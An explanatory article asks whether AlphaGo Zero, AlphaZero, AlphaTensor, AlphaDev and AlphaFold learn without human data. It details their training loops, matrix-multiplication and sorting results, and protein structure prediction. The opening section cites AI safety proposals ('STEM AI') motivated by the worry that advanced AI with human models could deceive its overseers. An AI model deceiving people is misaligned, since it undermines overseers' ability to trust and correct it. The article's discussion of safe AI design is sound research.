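# Do scientific and mathematical AI systems still learn without human data?

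## What it means for an AI system to learn without human data

Most AI systems learn from material that people have recorded or written, such as labelled photographs, books and web pages. A few learn without it, and the best known are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented in 2017. AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing only against itself, and AlphaZero did the same in chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

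Some AI safety researchers have hoped to build advanced AI that works only on science and mathematics and knows little or nothing about people, because they think such a system would be worse at deceiving them. Evan Hubinger called this idea "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), and cited theorem proving and protein folding as problems on which machine learning had already made significant progress. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* (2025), gave AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, as an example of AI that is capable but narrow and controllable, though AlphaGo first learned from human games.

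### From human games to self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 legal moves and 80 moves per game in chess, so no computer can play out every possible game. A program has to judge which moves are worth considering and which side is ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned to do both.

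AlphaGo first learned by imitating people. Its developers trained a neural network to predict the moves that highly ranked players had chosen in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an online Go server. The network predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in positions held out from training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier attempt. The developers then used reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. The network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely. After this stage, it beat the version trained only by imitation in more than 80% of games.

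A separate network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. When the team trained it on the human games, it memorised their outcomes, because positions from the same game are nearly identical and share one result. To fix this, the team trained it on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game.

Human play still shaped the finished program. When choosing a move, AlphaGo got its suggestions from the imitative network, which worked better in that role than the stronger RL network. The team guessed that this was because people consider a varied handful of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

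*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the human games altogether and learned *tabula rasa*, starting from random parameters and the rules of the game. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

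The 100–0 score overstates the benefit of self-play, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In tests, two of the design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means winning about 75% of games. The match against Master is a fairer test, since Master shared AlphaGo Zero's architecture and learning algorithm but started from human games. However, Master also kept some handcrafted features from the older programs, so the result doesn't prove that the human games held it back.

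To compare the sources of data directly, the team also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network only to predict the moves in the human games. The copy was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The self-taught program also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations nobody had known.

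In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then removed the parts of the method specific to Go and applied it to three games, with a fresh network for each and nearly identical settings. Its opponents in chess and shogi were Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs that relied on evaluation rules refined by human experts. A year later, in *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) published a fuller evaluation that gave each side three hours per game.

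| Game | Opponent | 2017 match, 100 games | 2018 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% of games |

AlphaZero learned chess through self-play, which replaced human data with computation. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, in which 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated the games and 64 trained the networks on them.

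### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero contains one neural network. For any position $s$, the network produces a vector $\mathbf{p}$, which assigns a probability to every possible move, and a number $v$, which estimates the outcome on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Training repeats four steps.

1. **Search.** Before each move the program runs many simulated lines of play (1,600 in AlphaGo Zero). This is tree search: exploring possible sequences of moves, here under the guidance of the network. At each position along the way, the simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

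$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that this move has led to so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how much to explore. The search favors moves that have turned out well, and moves that the network rated highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses that value to update the averages along the path.

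2. **Move.** The program converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and picks its move from them.

3. **Score.** The game continues to its end, and the rules give the result $z$: −1, 0 or +1.

4. **Train.** The program adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

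The first term pulls the estimate $v$ towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search produced. The third keeps the parameters small, which limits overfitting.

The next games use the updated network, and the cycle starts again.

Learning from self-play works because the search plays better than the network that guides it. AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 Elo when it played its top choice without search, and 5,185 with search. The network therefore always has a stronger player to copy, and once it has copied that player, the next search starts from better suggestions. This is still a kind of imitation, but the expert is the program's own search. The only new information from outside is the game's final result, $z$, which is also the only reliable information at the start, when the network's estimates are noise and its games are nearly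 random.

### What the loop takes for granted

The learning loop needs exact rules. AlphaZero uses them in its search to determine which position follows each move, but biologists have no such rules for a living cell.

Learning without human data requires a simulator that takes very little compute to run. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, with about 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, which adds up to more than a trillion simulations. The method would have been infeasible if each simulation had been a laboratory experiment.

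Learning without human data also requires a clear win condition. In Go, a scoring routine decides the winner of every finished game, so it acts as a verifier, a program that mechanically checks whether an answer is correct. Choosing the scoring rules still took some human care, because the rules people use are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders. The AlphaGo Zero team used Tromp-Taylor scoring for training instead.

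The most easily overlooked requirement is a single starting position. Every game of Go begins from an empty board, so a program that keeps practising from there meets the kinds of position it will face in a match. Because it plays against itself, the difficulty rises with its skill. In mathematics, each theorem is its own starting position, and no opponent adjusts the difficulty to the program's skill. Someone or something has to supply the theorems, preferably ones that are neither trivial nor impossible.

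### Six kinds of human input

General-purpose AI, by contrast, came to rely on human data. In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model, meaning a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a sequence. It learned from human text, mostly web pages and books. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Its success made pretraining, a first training stage on a large general body of data, the usual foundation for general systems. Hubinger's overview of safety proposals, published the same week as GPT-3, left open whether machine learning would scale as well on scientific problems as on language. In 2025 Aguirre wrote that most of AI's power stems from human-generated data.

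Many scientific systems fall somewhere between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, and for them a plain yes or no on human data is too blunt. What people put in comes in six kinds:

- Measurements made by people: the positions of atoms in a protein, which laboratories work out by experiment.
- Examples of people doing the task: the 160,000 games that AlphaGo learned to imitate.
- Problems set by people: questions from past mathematics competitions.
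- Pretraining text: the web pages and books behind GPT-3.
- Rules and libraries written by people: the rules of Go, or a collection of formal definitions for a program that checks proofs.
- Design choices: the decision to turn the search for faster ways of multiplying matrices into a single-player game, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, made before any training began.

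Measurements, examples, problems and text count as human data whenever a system trains on them. Rules and design choices usually do not, although a mathematical library does once someone trains a network on its proofs.

By this count, AlphaGo Zero used no human data but a fair amount of human input. Its designers gave it the rules, an input shaped like the board, and the knowledge that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. They took the network's architecture from image recognition and tuned the search settings in a preliminary run. DeepMind (2017) presented the program as a step towards "superhuman performance in the most challenging domains with no human input". No system will literally achieve that, because somebody has to define what counts as winning.

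### Human data and human models

A human model is a system's internal representation of how people think, behave or judge. A system trained on human data does not necessarily contain one. For example, people measure protein coordinates, but the numbers describe where atoms are, so a network that learns to predict them learns about molecules.

Text is different because people's beliefs and intentions help determine which word comes next. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark argued that a language model can predict text well only by accurately modelling its writers' goals. AlphaGo is an intermediate case because one of its networks predicted human moves, so it contained a model of people, but only of where they put stones.

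An AI system that learns without human data may still develop a model of humans. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant judged this much less likely for an AI trained in a computer-generated environment than for one trained on human text and video. They added that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them.

It is probably better to think of human modelling as a matter of degree. In a conversation transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah suggested a scale from 0 to 10. He argued that a system's place on it depends mainly on the task it is meant to do, and much less on where its feedback comes from. He qualified this by saying that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, while feedback on the steps that led to them tends to carry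 information about whoever gives it. AlphaZero is at the end with the least human modelling on both counts, because its task is to win a board game and its only feedback is the final score.

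## AlphaTensor and AlphaDev: AlphaZero's method applied to algorithms

Few scientific problems have exact rules, a fast simulator, a clear win condition and a fixed starting position. The search for faster algorithms has nearly all of these, because a computer can run a candidate algorithm, check its answers and count its steps. DeepMind applied AlphaZero's method to this kind of problem twice. AlphaTensor, published in *Nature* in October 2022, looked for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. AlphaDev, published in June 2023, looked for short programs that sort a handful of numbers. Neither system learned from examples of people doing the task, though people put considerable work into turning each task into a game.

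### Matrix multiplication as a tensor

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two 2 × 2 matrices $A$ and $B$, number the entries of each one row by row, so that $A$ has $a_1, a_2$ on top and $a_3, a_4$ below. The first entry of the product is $c_1 = a_1b_1 + a_2b_3$. The other three entries are also sums of two products, so the school method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

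$$
\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_1+a_4)(b_1+b_4) & \qquad c_1 &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7\\
m_2 &= (a_3+a_4)\,b_1 & c_2 &= m_3+m_5\\
m_3 &= a_1(b_2-b_4) & c_3 &= m_2+m_4\\
m_4 &= a_4(b_3-b_1) & c_4 &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6\\
m_5 &= (a_1+a_2)\,b_4 & &\\
m_6 &= (a_3-a_1)(b_1+b_2) & &\\
m_7 &= (a_2-a_4)(b_3+b_4) & &
\end{aligned}
$$

Strassen's method needs more additions, so it is hardly worth using for single numbers. It is useful for large matrices because the formulas still hold when each $a$ and $b$ is a block of a bigger matrix. Adding two blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them, and a program can apply the same formulas again inside each of the seven block products.

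A method that multiplies $n \times n$ matrices with $R$ multiplications can be applied recursively to larger matrices. Each level of recursion divides the matrix size by $n$ and multiplies the number of products by $R$, so two $N \times N$ matrices take about $N^{\log_n R}$ multiplications. For $2 \times 2$ matrices, the school method uses 8 multiplications, which gives an exponent of $\log_2 8 = 3$, and Strassen's uses 7, which gives $\log_2 7 \approx 2.807$. Saving one multiplication on a small matrix therefore lowers the exponent for large matrices.

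Every method of this kind corresponds to a way of breaking up one three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor. For 2 × 2 matrices the tensor $T_2$ is a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. The entry at position $(i,j,k)$ is 1 if the product $a_i b_j$ belongs in $c_k$, and 0 otherwise, which gives eight ones in total. A multiplication method with $R$ steps is a decomposition

$$T_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{u}^{(r)} \otimes \mathbf{v}^{(r)} \otimes \mathbf{w}^{(r)}$$

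Here $\mathbf{u} \otimes \mathbf{v} \otimes \mathbf{w}$ is a rank-one tensor, the cube whose entry at $(i,j,k)$ is $u_i v_j w_k$. Each term encodes one multiplication. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ lists how much of each $a$ goes into the first factor, $\mathbf{v}$ lists how much of each $b$ goes into the second, and $\mathbf{w}$ lists how much of the product goes into each $c$. For example, Strassen's $m_1$ has $\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{w} = (1,0,0,1)$, because it multiplies $a_1+a_4$ by $b_1+b_4$ and contributes to $c_1$ and $c_4$.

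The number of terms equals the number of multiplications, so a decomposition with fewer terms gives a faster method. Finding the shortest decomposition is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast general procedure. In 2022 the minimum number of multiplications was still unknown even for 3 × 3 matrices.

### Playing TensorGame

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for short decompositions into a single-player game, TensorGame. The starting position is the tensor $T_n$. On each move the player chooses three vectors, and the program subtracts the rank-one tensor they form from the current position. The game ends when every entry is zero.

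Each move earns a reward of −1, so the shortest game gets the best score. If the player has not reached zero after 125 moves, the game stops with an extra penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of terms still needed to clear the tensor. A game that reaches zero is also a proof that the resulting algorithm is correct, since terms that reduce $T_n$ exactly to zero must add up to $T_n$.

In the 2 × 2 game, the school method takes eight moves, each of which removes a single 1, and scores −8. Strassen's method scores −7, but whichever of its moves is played first increases the number of non-zero entries. Playing $m_1$ first removes two of the eight ones and puts −1 in six places that held 0, so the tensor goes from 8 non-zero entries to 12. Each of the other six moves would leave ten. A player who only made moves that reduced the number of non-zero entries would never find Strassen's method.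 A good player has to estimate how many more moves a position needs, and AlphaTensor's neural network learns to do this.

AlphaTensor otherwise learns through the AlphaZero loop, which the team changed in two ways to suit the game:

- **Sampling moves.** TensorGame offers more than $10^{12}$ possible moves in most interesting cases, compared with hundreds in Go, so the network can't give every move a probability. It generates a small sample of moves, and the search considers only those.
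- **Optimistic evaluation.** TensorGame involves no opponent and no chance, and a single excellent game is enough. The search therefore uses the top end of the range of outcomes that the network predicts, where AlphaZero uses the average.

### Learning from problems built backwards

In self-play, even an untrained agent that moves at random wins some games and can learn from them. TensorGame has no opponent, and random moves will practically never reduce a large tensor to exactly zero. An untrained agent gets some guidance from the penalty for unfinished games but would rarely succeed.

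The team got around this by generating solved examples backwards. Decomposing a tensor is hard, but adding up rank-one terms is easy, so a program drew random vectors, added up their rank-one tensors, and stored the sum with its terms. It made 5 million examples this way, each with a random number of terms. For ordinary arithmetic, it made 80% of the vector entries 0 and nearly all the others 1 or −1. The network learned to predict the terms from the tensor using these examples, which the team called synthetic demonstrations.

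For the first 10,000 training steps, 90% of the training data came from the demonstrations and 10% from AlphaTensor's own games. After that, 70% came from its own games, 25% from the demonstrations and 5% from its best past games. Fawzi and colleagues repeated the 4 × 4 experiment in ordinary arithmetic several times, removing one component each time.

| Version of AlphaTensor | Multiplications found for 4 × 4 |
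|---|---|
| No synthetic demonstrations | 64 |
| Synthetic demonstrations only, no games of its own | 60 |
| No changes of basis | 58 |
| No random sign changes and reorderings | 53 |
| No extra training on its best games | 52 |
| Complete system | 49 |

AlphaTensor learned nothing useful about this problem from its own games alone, since it needed as many multiplications as the school method, 4³ = 64. Training on demonstrations alone lowered the count to 60, and combining the two lowered it to 49, the same as applying Strassen's method twice. The table has only one figure per version, so a small gap such as 52 against 53 means little, but the gap between 64 and 49 is large.

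Synthetic demonstrations, like the human games that AlphaGo imitated, give the network finished solutions to copy. But they contain no human data, because a program generates random solutions and then computes the problem that each one solves. It is slightly surprising that they help so much, since the random tensors have different properties from the matrix multiplication tensors. The method works only for problems that are easy to construct from their solutions, and most scientific problems aren't like that.

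### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Strassen's method applied twice takes 7² = 49, and nobody had improved on that for this case since 1969. The new method also works on blocks of larger matrices, so it lowers the exponent in the multiplication count from $\log_4 49 \approx 2.807$ to $\log_4 47 \approx 2.777$. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five levels of recursion take 47⁵ ≈ 229 million multiplications instead of 49⁵ ≈ 282 million, about 19% fewer. The school method takes 1,074 million.

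The method with 47 multiplications doesn't work for ordinary numbers. The team used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution, to look for a way to make it work by changing some of the 1s to −1s. The solver proved that no such choice of signs exists, though a different method with 47 multiplications might work. For ordinary 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaTensor only matched the existing method's 49 multiplications.

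AlphaTensor did set records in ordinary arithmetic for other sizes. The best known method for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix had used 80 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found one that uses 76. By combining its methods for small matrices, the team improved the best known count for more than 70 sizes up to 12 × 12. Later searches, including flip graph search, which uses no neural network, have beaten some of AlphaTensor's counts.

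AlphaTensor also found at least 14,235 new ways to multiply ordinary 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, no two of them equivalent. Before 2022, the only known way was to apply Strassen's method twice.

The results depended on which matrix sizes the agent trained on. The agent that found the method with 47 multiplications had trained on every size up to 5 × 5 at once, while an agent that trained only on 4 × 4 matrices got no lower than 49. To find out why, the team started a new agent with AlphaTensor's solutions for two smaller problems, 3 × 3 by 3 × 4 and 3 × 4 by 4 × 4. This agent quickly rediscovered the method with 47 multiplications, but agents that received only one of the two solutions did not. The smaller problems seem to have helped the agent learn, partly as a well-matched opponent does in Go.

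In one case, people generalized what AlphaTensor found. AlphaTensor looked for ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Its solutions for small sizes had a visible pattern, but it could not state or prove a general rule. Fawzi and colleagues extended the pattern to every size $n$ and proved that it works with about $n^2/2$ multiplications, half as many as the best earlier method needed.

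The team also rewarded AlphaTensor for finding algorithms that ran quickly on a real chip. After each successful game, a server built the algorithm, ran it on the target hardware and returned its speed relative to Strassen's. On one of Google's specialised AI chips, the algorithm AlphaTensor found multiplied 8,192 × 8,192 matrices 10.3% faster than the standard routine, compared with 6.6% for Strassen's method applied twice. The speed measurements were physical but automatic, so only time limited how many AlphaTensor could get.

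### What people supplied to AlphaTensor

*Nature*'s readers learned that AlphaTensor was "trained from scratch", which is accurate in the sense that its network started from random parameters and saw no algorithms that people had designed. People did supply a large amount of mathematics in other forms:

- **The tensor formulation.** Researchers had long known that multiplication methods are decompositions of a tensor. Without this fact there would have been no game to play.
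- **The allowed coefficients.** The entries of every vector had to come from the set {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}, or {0, 1} for arithmetic modulo 2. This kept the search manageable, but Fawzi and colleagues name it as a limitation, because an efficient method with other coefficients would be out of reach.
- **Changes of basis.** The same multiplication problem can be written as many different tensors, and a solution to one of them converts into a solution to all the others. The team generated 100,000 such versions and let AlphaTensor play them in parallel, so it needed to succeed in only one. When the team removed this, the 4 × 4 result went from 49 to 58. It also loosened the limit on coefficients, and some of the converted solutions contained numbers as low as −4.
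- **A network built around the problem's symmetry.** Reordering the slices of a tensor doesn't change how many terms it needs, and the designers chose an architecture that ignores the order of rows and columns. They also showed the network randomly reordered and sign-flipped copies of each position.

AlphaTensor never trained on a person's solution, so it learned without human data. People contributed mainly through design choices, and in the ablations some of those choices each saved several multiplications. The board symmetries built into AlphaGo Zero gave it similar help on a smaller scale.

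### AlphaDev and the assembly game

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) applied the same approach to computer programs. Programs that sort long lists usually split them into smaller and smaller pieces and call a short routine to sort each piece once it has only a few elements. These routines run so often that programmers had already tuned them heavily. AlphaDev's task was to write better ones in assembly, the language whose instructions correspond directly to what a processor does.

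In AssemblyGame, the player writes a program one instruction at a time. The position has two parts:

- the program so far
- the contents of the processor's registers (its small, fast storage slots) and memory after running that program on a set of test inputs

Each move adds one instruction, such as copying a value, comparing two values, or copying a value only if the last comparison had a certain result.

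The reward also has two parts, correctness and speed. For correctness, the environment runs the program on test sequences and compares the output with the sorted order. Three numbers have just 13 possible orderings, counting ties, so a program that only compares and moves values can be tested on every case. For speed, the environment either penalises each extra instruction or measures how long the program takes on real machines.

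Measuring running time is slow and noisy, so AlphaDev's network predicts correctness and running time separately. The search uses the predicted time, and the team had to measure fewer than 0.002% of the programs AlphaDev generated. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but its input was only assembly instructions from its own games, with no text or code written by people.

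AlphaDev began training with a random network and started each game with an empty program. Nature Asia quotes the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama, who said the approach is powerful because it learns from a reward signal without guidance from training examples. He also praised its ability to tackle problems without prior knowledge, which is a little too generous. The team restricted AlphaDev to a small subset of x86 instructions and banned illegal or wasteful moves. Some of these bans encode what a good sorting program looks like. AlphaDev had to read memory locations in order, could read and write each one only once, and could not make two comparisons in a row.

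Mankowitz and colleagues gave the search more help for lists of six to eight numbers. The number of test sequences grows quickly, from 4,683 for six numbers to 47,293 for seven, but they extended a classical sorting theorem to show that 64 and 128 are enough, respectively. The search also used correct but suboptimal demonstrations, so "from scratch" describes these results less well. The resulting programs saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

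### Shorter programs and faster sorting

The team compared AlphaDev with sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that need no branching (if-then jumps). AlphaDev also wrote routines for lists of varying length, which require branching.

| Task | AlphaDev, instructions | Human benchmark, instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Sort exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
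| Sort exactly 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 |

A compare-and-swap takes four instructions: one copy, one comparison and two conditional copies. Sorting three numbers takes three compare-and-swaps, plus three instructions to load the numbers and three to store them, for a total of 18. AlphaDev found that one of the copies was unnecessary, which reduced the total to 17. Justine (2023), a programmer, published an annotated listing of the code that marks the deleted line.

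The copy is unnecessary because the first compare-and-swap already guarantees that, of the three numbers A, B and C, B is no larger than C. The program later needs the smallest of the three, which the usual code computes as the minimum of A, B and C. Because B is never larger than C, the minimum of A and B gives the same answer with one fewer instruction. The team named this trick the AlphaDev swap move.

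To sort up to four numbers, the human benchmark checks how many there are and jumps to a separate sorting network for each length. AlphaDev's routine instead sorts the first three numbers and, if there is a fourth, runs a simplified routine to put it in place. When the team trained AlphaDev on measured running time, its three variable-length routines were about 4–6% faster than the human benchmarks.

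The routines for three, four and five numbers then went into libc++, the standard C++ library of the open-source compiler project LLVM, which millions of people use. This was the first change to the library's versions of these routines in over a decade. People translated AlphaDev's assembly back into C++ and submitted it for review. For five numbers, they chose a version with 43 instructions over the one with 42 because it gave more efficient C++.

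Mankowitz and colleagues measured how much time the new library code saved. These are their figures for 32-bit integers on three processors:

| Numbers to sort | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 51% | 60% |
| 5 | 71% | 61% | 70% |
| 16 | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| 1,024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 1.7% | no clear difference |

The gain shrinks on longer lists because the short routines take up only a small part of the sorting time. For decimal numbers on the Intel processor, the new code was slightly slower on most lists of 16 or more items.

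Google DeepMind (2023) announced that AlphaDev's algorithms surpassed those that "scientists and engineers" had honed over decades. The instruction counts support this, but the large speed-ups in the table come mostly from the switch to branchless code, since removing one instruction out of 18 can't cut the running time in half. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both this switch and the swap move. Processors guess which way a branch will go and lose time when they guess wrong, so branchless code often runs much faster on unpredictable data. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already measured significant speed-ups in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015), using branchless sorting networks for the small subarrays in quicksort, a common sorting algorithm.

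Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) found that quicksort using AlphaDev's sorting routines ran 1.5 times as fast as classical quicksort on lists of 10,000 numbers that were already in order. This comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AlphaDev's contribution and how much from branchless code.

### Searching without learning

To test whether RL was necessary, the AlphaDev team built a stochastic search method for comparison. It makes random changes to a program, usually keeps those that improve it, and learns nothing from one attempt to the next. The team gave it at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev and ran it in two ways.

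In the cold start, the search began with an empty program, as AlphaDev did. It failed to find the shortest routine for three, four or five numbers, and found no solution for the variable-length tasks. In the warm start, it began with a correct, nearly optimal sorting program and matched AlphaDev on all three fixed lengths with less computation.

For these small problems, then, starting from one good program could replace everything AlphaDev had learned. A human example helped less on the variable-length tasks, where the search stayed close to its starting program and AlphaDev found faster routines. AlphaDev also explored at most 12 million programs, while the stochastic search explored as many as 31 trillion. The comparison does favor AlphaDev in one respect. The stochastic search was too slow to optimise running time directly, so it minimised the number of instructions, which is a poor guide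 to speed once a program branches.

In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) later got the same kind of result without learning or an example. Their program systematically explores partial sorting routines, merges those that behave identically, and favors those that have already removed most of the disorder. It ran on an ordinary laptop.

| Numbers to sort | Systematic search | AlphaDev |
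|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

The AlphaDev times come from its own paper, since Ullrich and Hack had no code to rerun. Their fastest setting also discards some partial programs that could have led to a shortest solution. With a more careful setting, they listed all 5,602 shortest routines for sorting three numbers. AlphaDev's routine was good but not exceptional. It took 6.7 milliseconds in their test, compared with 5.8 for the fastest and 10.9 for the slowest. A short C++ function they wrote by hand took 6.6 milliseconds, and a plain version with three if-statements took 27.7, which again suggests that avoiding branches matters far more than saving an instruction.

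They also explained why AlphaDev only matched the human-designed routine for sorting four numbers. After two weeks of exhaustive search, they proved that no shorter routine exists with the instructions AlphaDev could use, so the standard sorting network was already as short as possible.

These results show that learning was unnecessary for short, branchless sorting routines, but they don't show that AlphaDev relied on human data or that the problem was easy. Ullrich and Hack tried many existing general-purpose tools, and none could produce a routine that sorts more than three numbers. Their own search succeeded because they built in knowledge about sorting by hand, including a measure of how close a partial program is to completion. AlphaDev's network had to learn such a measure from its games. For a problem this small, it was more efficient to supply human expertise than to use computation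 to learn it.

Ullrich and Hack's search also covers only programs without branches, so it doesn't apply to AlphaDev's variable-length routines or its result on VarInt, a format that stores small numbers in fewer bytes. AlphaDev's program for reading single VarInt values ran in about a third of the time the human benchmark took. But AlphaDev's team checked that program on 80 inputs covering common cases, which is weaker evidence of correctness than the exhaustive tests for sorting.

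### The limits of the chosen instructions

The AlphaDev team also claimed to have proved, by checking about $10^{32}$ programs, that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) gives two counterexamples, a 14-instruction program with a loop and a 15-instruction program without branches that looks up each number's final position in a small table. Ullrich and Hack confirmed that 17 is the minimum if the program may only copy, compare and conditionally copy, which is presumably what the AlphaDev team meant.

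Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. In Neri's tests, AlphaDev's routine took 6–29% longer, depending on the processor and compiler. When Ullrich and Hack compared the two, AlphaDev's was slightly faster on its own, but Neri's was faster inside larger sorting programs. *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev*, from the company mimicry, used vector instructions, which process several values at once, and reported running times 13–41% shorter for three numbers, depending on the processor.

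AlphaDev could not have found Neri's table lookup or mimicry's vector code, however long it trained, because the instructions they need were not among its legal moves. AlphaTensor's fixed set of coefficients similarly limits what it can find. Go players don't face this limitation because the rules of Go define the problem, whereas AlphaDev's designers chose its legal moves, and their choice excluded some of the best programs.

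## AlphaFold: learning from measured protein structures

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev could practise without human data because a computer can score a multiplication method or a sorting program by testing it. No program can quickly check the predicted shape of a protein, so DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict shapes from structures that laboratories had measured. Its parameters started out random, as AlphaTensor's did, but it was not *tabula rasa* because it needed those measurements. Every later version has also needed them.

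### The protein structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that, with some exceptions, the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. In principle, a program could predict the shape from the sequence, but for decades none did so reliably.

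*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) compares predicting protein structures to playing Go. Both have an enormous search space and a clear measure of success, which for proteins is agreement with experiment. A chain of 100 amino acids that tried shapes at random would need about $10^{52}$ years to find the right one, although most simple proteins fold within milliseconds to seconds. Unlike a Go program, which can generate its own games, a protein program can't generate its own measurements.

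### What AlphaFold 2 learned from

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the second version of the system, which takes three inputs:

- the protein's amino acid sequence
- an alignment, which lists the sequences of related proteins, many of them from other species, with matching positions lined up
- templates, which are measured structures of a few similar proteins, where any exist

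The alignment contains clues about which amino acids touch. If two of them are in contact, a mutation in one often spoils the fit unless the other changes too. The two positions therefore tend to change together during evolution, and an alignment of many related proteins shows which pairs do.

The first part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Over 48 blocks, each table updates the other. The designers also built in a geometric rule about triangles: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The second part, the structure module, treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid body. It starts them all at the same point, then moves and rotates them into place. The result then goes back through the network, for four passes in all.

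Training pulls the predicted positions towards the measured ones. The main term of the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k,i}\min\left(d,\ \left\lVert R_k^{-1}(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{t}_k)-\hat{R}_k^{-1}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i-\hat{\mathbf{t}}_k)\right\rVert\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the predicted position of atom $i$, while $R_k$ and $\mathbf{t}_k$ are the predicted rotation and position of amino acid $k$. Hats mark the measured values, $N$ is the number of pairs $(k,i)$, and $d$ caps the penalty for any one pair. For each amino acid, the formula computes the distance between every atom's predicted and measured positions relative to that amino acid. The measured coordinates are the training target, as the game's result $z$ is in AlphaZero's loss. A computer can determine $z$ from the rules of Go with almost no computation, whereas $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ has to be measured in a laboratory.

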